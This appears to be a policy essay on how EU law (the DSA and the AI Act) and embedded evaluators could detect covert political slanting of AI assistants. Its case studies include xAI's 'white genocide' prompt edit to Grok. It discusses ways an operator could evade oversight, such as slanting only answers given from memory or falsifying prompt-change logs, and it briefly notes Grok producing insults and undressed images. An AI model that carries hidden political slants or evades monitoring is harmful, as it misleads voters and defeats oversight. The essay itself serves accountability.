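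The Commission's strongest powers are in Articles 69 and 72. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy records, seal rooms and question staff about algorithms. If the company resists, national authorities have to help, with police if necessary. These inspections can only take place within the EU, so inspectors could enter OpenAI's Dublin office but not its headquarters in San Francisco. Article 72 partly makes up for this by letting the Commission order a company to open its databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep any documents needed to check compliance. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to help. It has adopted detailed rules for using both articles.

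A company that breaks the DSA risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Misleading the Commission or refusing an inspection can cost up to 1 percent, and the Commission can add daily penalties until the company complies.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE) on 31 August 2026, a category that until then included only Google Search and Bing. The Digital Services Act has no category for AI assistants. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which responds to prompts and can also search the web. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That equals about a third of the EU's population,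 but it doesn't show how many users ask about politics. The Commission published the figure without endorsing OpenAI's method of counting.

Reports give different start dates for the new duties. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land the end of December. The Commission's release gives OpenAI four months, "i.e. by January 2027", and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* also names January. The four months run from notification, so the duties should begin around the turn of the year. In early December 2026, OpenAI was not yet required to produce a risk assessment.

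It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the 159.1 million are users of its search function, and that many conversations don't involve a web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then also have to assess. Even if that argument fails, they think the duty to assess risks allows a broader examination of the model, including its training data and choice of sources.

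Their broader reading is plausible for political questions. The same model writes answers with and without search, so an assessment of search answers that ignored the model's training and instructions would leave out much of what produces them. Most questions about a current election probably trigger a search, as they usually did in Anthropic's tests. Limiting inspection to search answers would matter more for questions that need no recent news, such as what a party stands for or whether a past government was corrupt. An operator could slant only the answers ChatGPT gives from memory, then argue that the Commission had no authority to inspect them.

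OpenAI has to repeat its assessment before it launches a feature with a critical impact, but the law firm Slaughter and May notes that AI products change constantly and there is little guidance on what counts. A new shopping tool is clearly a feature, but a new sentence in the system prompt may not be, even though it could alter every answer about a candidate.

Voters will also have to wait to read any of this. The first companies the Commission designated took on their duties in August 2023 and published their first risk assessments and audits in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear in spring 2028, about a year after France elects its next president. The Commission can ask for the documents much earlier.

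### What the powers have produced so far

The Commission's longest case is against Musk's X, which it began investigating in December 2023. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system, the software that selects posts for users. It also ordered X to keep records of any changes to that system until the end of the year.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was behind an account, and that its advertising record was unreliable and hard to use. The third ground was that X had obstructed researchers, who, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, could no longer access its data independently and faced many obstacles when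 they requested access. None of the grounds concerned the content of posts. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's other businesses.

X had 90 working days to fix its advertising record and researcher access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan and gave the company another six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). If X keeps to the plan, researchers will get proper access in January 2027, more than three years after the case began, which is enough time for a country to hold two national elections.

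Other cases have been slow too. The Commission took 19 months from opening proceedings to fining the shopping site Temu €200 million in May 2026, and the DSA sets no deadline. The decision is still useful for AI because Temu was fined for failing to assess risks properly. If OpenAI wrote a superficial account of how its staff could slant election answers, the Commission could punish that without proving that anyone had slanted answers.

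Grok came under scrutiny much later than X's other systems. In July 2025, after Grok insulted Polish politicians including the prime minister, Donald Tusk, Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate. The Commission opened a formal case only on 26 January 2026, after X users had been asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Earlier that month, the Commission had ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two lines of inquiry. One concerns whether X properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform. The other extends the 2023 case to cover recommendations, which X had announced it would move to a Grok-based system. X must also write a special risk report on Grok, according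 to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk, although Grok had been part of X since 2024. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so leaving it out broke the rules. Her wider concern is that a company that decides for itself what to assess can leave out its most troublesome product. When she published on 3 December, the Commission had not announced a decision in the Grok case.

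Risk reports are at least becoming easier to read. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a library they built that lets anyone search the reports and audits with an AI assistant, with links to the original pages. Search can find what a company wrote, but Vergnolle needed legal analysis to show that an omission mattered.

### The first researchers with a right to data

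Vetted researchers have been able to apply for data since 29 October 2025. A company has 15 days to object to a request because it lacks the data or because disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. A company that objects has to propose an alternative, and the national regulator then has 15 days to decide.

By the end of 2025 the German regulator had received only eight applications, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them, PPC Land reports. In one project that bears directly on political information, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. From January, OpenAI will have to deal with similar requests.

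Companies and researchers may disagree about what researchers can request, since the law never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only predefined sets of aggregated, anonymous figures. Such figures might show how many Spaniards asked ChatGPT about an election, but not what it told them. To detect a slant, researchers would need the answers, with names removed, and the instructions ChatGPT had when it wrote them. According to the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on a September conference, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the German researcher Katrin Weller finds Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution.

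### The AI Act and the model underneath

The DSA regulates services, and the EU's AI Act regulates the general-purpose models they run on, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Developers must document how they trained a model and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations are among the most powerful, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

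The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test a model itself, with access that may extend to the source code. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists "harmful manipulation" of large populations as one of four risks they should always examine. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, which includes that risk.

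These powers are well suited to investigating a slant that a developer trained into the model, including secret loyalties that outside questioning can miss. Inspectors could ask where the training examples came from and who selected them. The powers are less suited to investigating an edited system prompt, because the prompt is part of the finished product and editing it doesn't change the model. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also centres on a model's most advanced capabilities, which aren't needed to answer questions about a mayor. An official who wanted to examine both the model and its instructions would therefore need to use the AI Act and the DSA together.

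### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders already have more access than any regulator is known to have had. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

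| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Commission under the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic, by agreement | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor | The Commission, within the law |
| What the company can keep from the public | Narrow redactions, but no veto on reports | Confidential information; it can also request a delay | Confidential information and trade secrets |
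| If the company refuses access | The evaluators can only say so or leave | The assessors can only say so or leave | Fines and daily penalties |

Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a separate review of Anthropic's claims about the risk from its models, METR said that examples withheld from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

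These evaluators mostly look for catastrophic risks, such as models that escape human control, and nobody has announced an assignment to check for political slant. But they know how these companies work, and they don't answer to a government that wants favourable coverage. However, they depend on the company's cooperation. An owner who intended to slant an assistant before an election could decline to renew the agreement, or keep political instructions outside its scope. A law could require a dominant operator to accept evaluators it cannot dismiss.

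### Would anyone have caught the Grok edit?

The "white genocide" edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, which xAI undid in less than two days, is a good test of these tools because the facts are fairly clear. The table assumes that the law applied to Grok as part of X, as Vergnolle argues.

| Tool | Would it have caught the edit? | Who, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | No, because X's reports left Grok out | Nobody |
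| Mitigation (35) | It might have prevented the edit, if X had made approval impossible to bypass | X's own staff, beforehand |
| Yearly audit (37) | Only in retrospect, and only if the auditors examined Grok | Auditors, months later |
| Advertising record (39) | No, because the edit was not an advert | Nobody |
| Data for authorities (40) | Only after a complaint or news report | The Commission or Irish regulator, weeks later |
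| Data for vetted researchers (40) | No, because applications opened only in October 2025 | Nobody |
| Public data for researchers (40) | Yes, with working access to Grok's public replies | Researchers, within hours |
| Inspection (69) | No, but it could have identified the person responsible | The Commission, weeks or months later |
| Access to algorithms (72) | Only with a standing order covering changes to Grok's prompt | The Commission, the same day |
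| AI Act | No, because enforcement started in August 2026 | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if xAI had given them a live view of the prompt | The evaluators, the same day |

X was obstructing access to public data, the DSA tool most likely to have detected the problem, but users and reporters found it within hours anyway. For such a crude edit, the law would have been useful mainly afterwards, when the Commission could have demanded xAI's log of prompt changes, its internal messages and an interview with the person who made the edit, to establish whether anyone had ordered it. The order to keep records then in force covered X's recommender system, so it may not have protected these documents.

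Suppose someone edits the prompt of a dominant assistant that answers in private, and the only effect is softer answers about a minister's business dealings. No public post would reveal the edit, and outside tests would probably miss it. A yearly audit would come too late for the election, and the Commission would have no reason to inspect a company nobody had complained about, so only standing access would reveal the edit in time.

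The Commission may already have the power under Article 72 to order the operator to keep every version of its system prompt, filter rules and source rules, with the name of whoever approved each change, and to let inspectors read the record as it is updated. Prompts are short, so storing them would cost almost nothing, and a small team could review the changes that touch on politics. A court might find continuous access excessive for a company under no suspicion, but an order covering only the months before an election would be easier to defend. An owner with control of the servers could still falsify the record. The operator could make this harder by sending the regulator a digital fingerprint of each version as it goes live, so that a version altered later would not match.

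### A political body with a key to the prompts

The Commission is not a neutral regulator. National governments nominate its members, the European Parliament approves them, and the Commission investigates, decides and fines in the same case. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, published a letter warning Musk about his legal obligations hours before Musk was due to interview Donald Trump live on X. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president. Whatever he intended, a European official had used a platform law to pressure an owner over interviewing an American presidential candidate. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which examines the X case, finds enforcement substantially opaque because few of the legal documents are public.

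The DSA contains checks on the Commission. A company can see most of the case file and has at least 14 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission must publish its decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. So far the courts have mostly sided with the Commission. Zalando, Amazon and the porn site Stripchat all lost challenges in the EU's General Court to their designation, and Amazon's one success, a temporary delay in publishing details of its advertisers, was overturned on appeal (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). X's challenge to its fine will probably be the first test of how closely judges examine a DSA penalty.

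If a government wants to capture its country's dominant assistant, an inspector in Brussels has one clear advantage over a national inspector, because no single government controls the one in Brussels. But the Commission has political interests of its own. For example, its officials should not judge ChatGPT's answer to a voter who asks whether to support a party that wants to leave the EU. Any standing access to prompts would be safer with an independent agency whose head the Commission could not dismiss.

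American officials make the broader charge that the DSA is a tool of censorship. In December 2025 the State Department barred Breton and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress speech. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's case at the General Court. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission enforced the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

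The fines imposed so far do not fit the charge well. X was fined for deceptive checkmarks, a poor record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers, and the larger fines went to Temu and AliExpress, which are Chinese-owned shopping sites. Peers notes that nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American. Banning a platform requires a court's involvement and, in essence, the platform's refusal to remove illegal content.

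The charge is stronger against Article 35. A company has to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase that could cover lawful opinions, and it could be fined 6 percent of its turnover for a mistake. The law also tells companies to protect free expression, but a cautious company may worry more about the fine. As with a fairness duty, an AI operator could comply most easily by having its assistant refuse political questions. Inspection powers don't create that incentive, because a company can show officials a prompt without having to change it. Europe could keep those powers and, for political answers, limit Article 35 to preventing secret or unauthorised changes.

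Companies also object that inspection exposes their secrets. A published filter rule can teach people how to get around it, and a rival would value a description of how OpenAI trains its models. The DSA addresses much of this by binding officials and auditors to professional secrecy, allowing confidential versions of reports, and letting companies propose other data when a researcher's request touches on trade secrets. An operator could still use that right to stall, and a delay of a few weeks can keep data from researchers until after an election.

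Secrecy also protects officials. If an inspector read an assistant's instructions about the Commission and telephoned to suggest a kinder wording, neither side would have to tell the public. The operator and the agency should each have to publish every request about political answers, including informal ones, within days. Users' conversations need stricter protection than the assistant's instructions, because conversations reveal people's political opinions. Inspectors can check a company's instructions and change log without reading any conversations.
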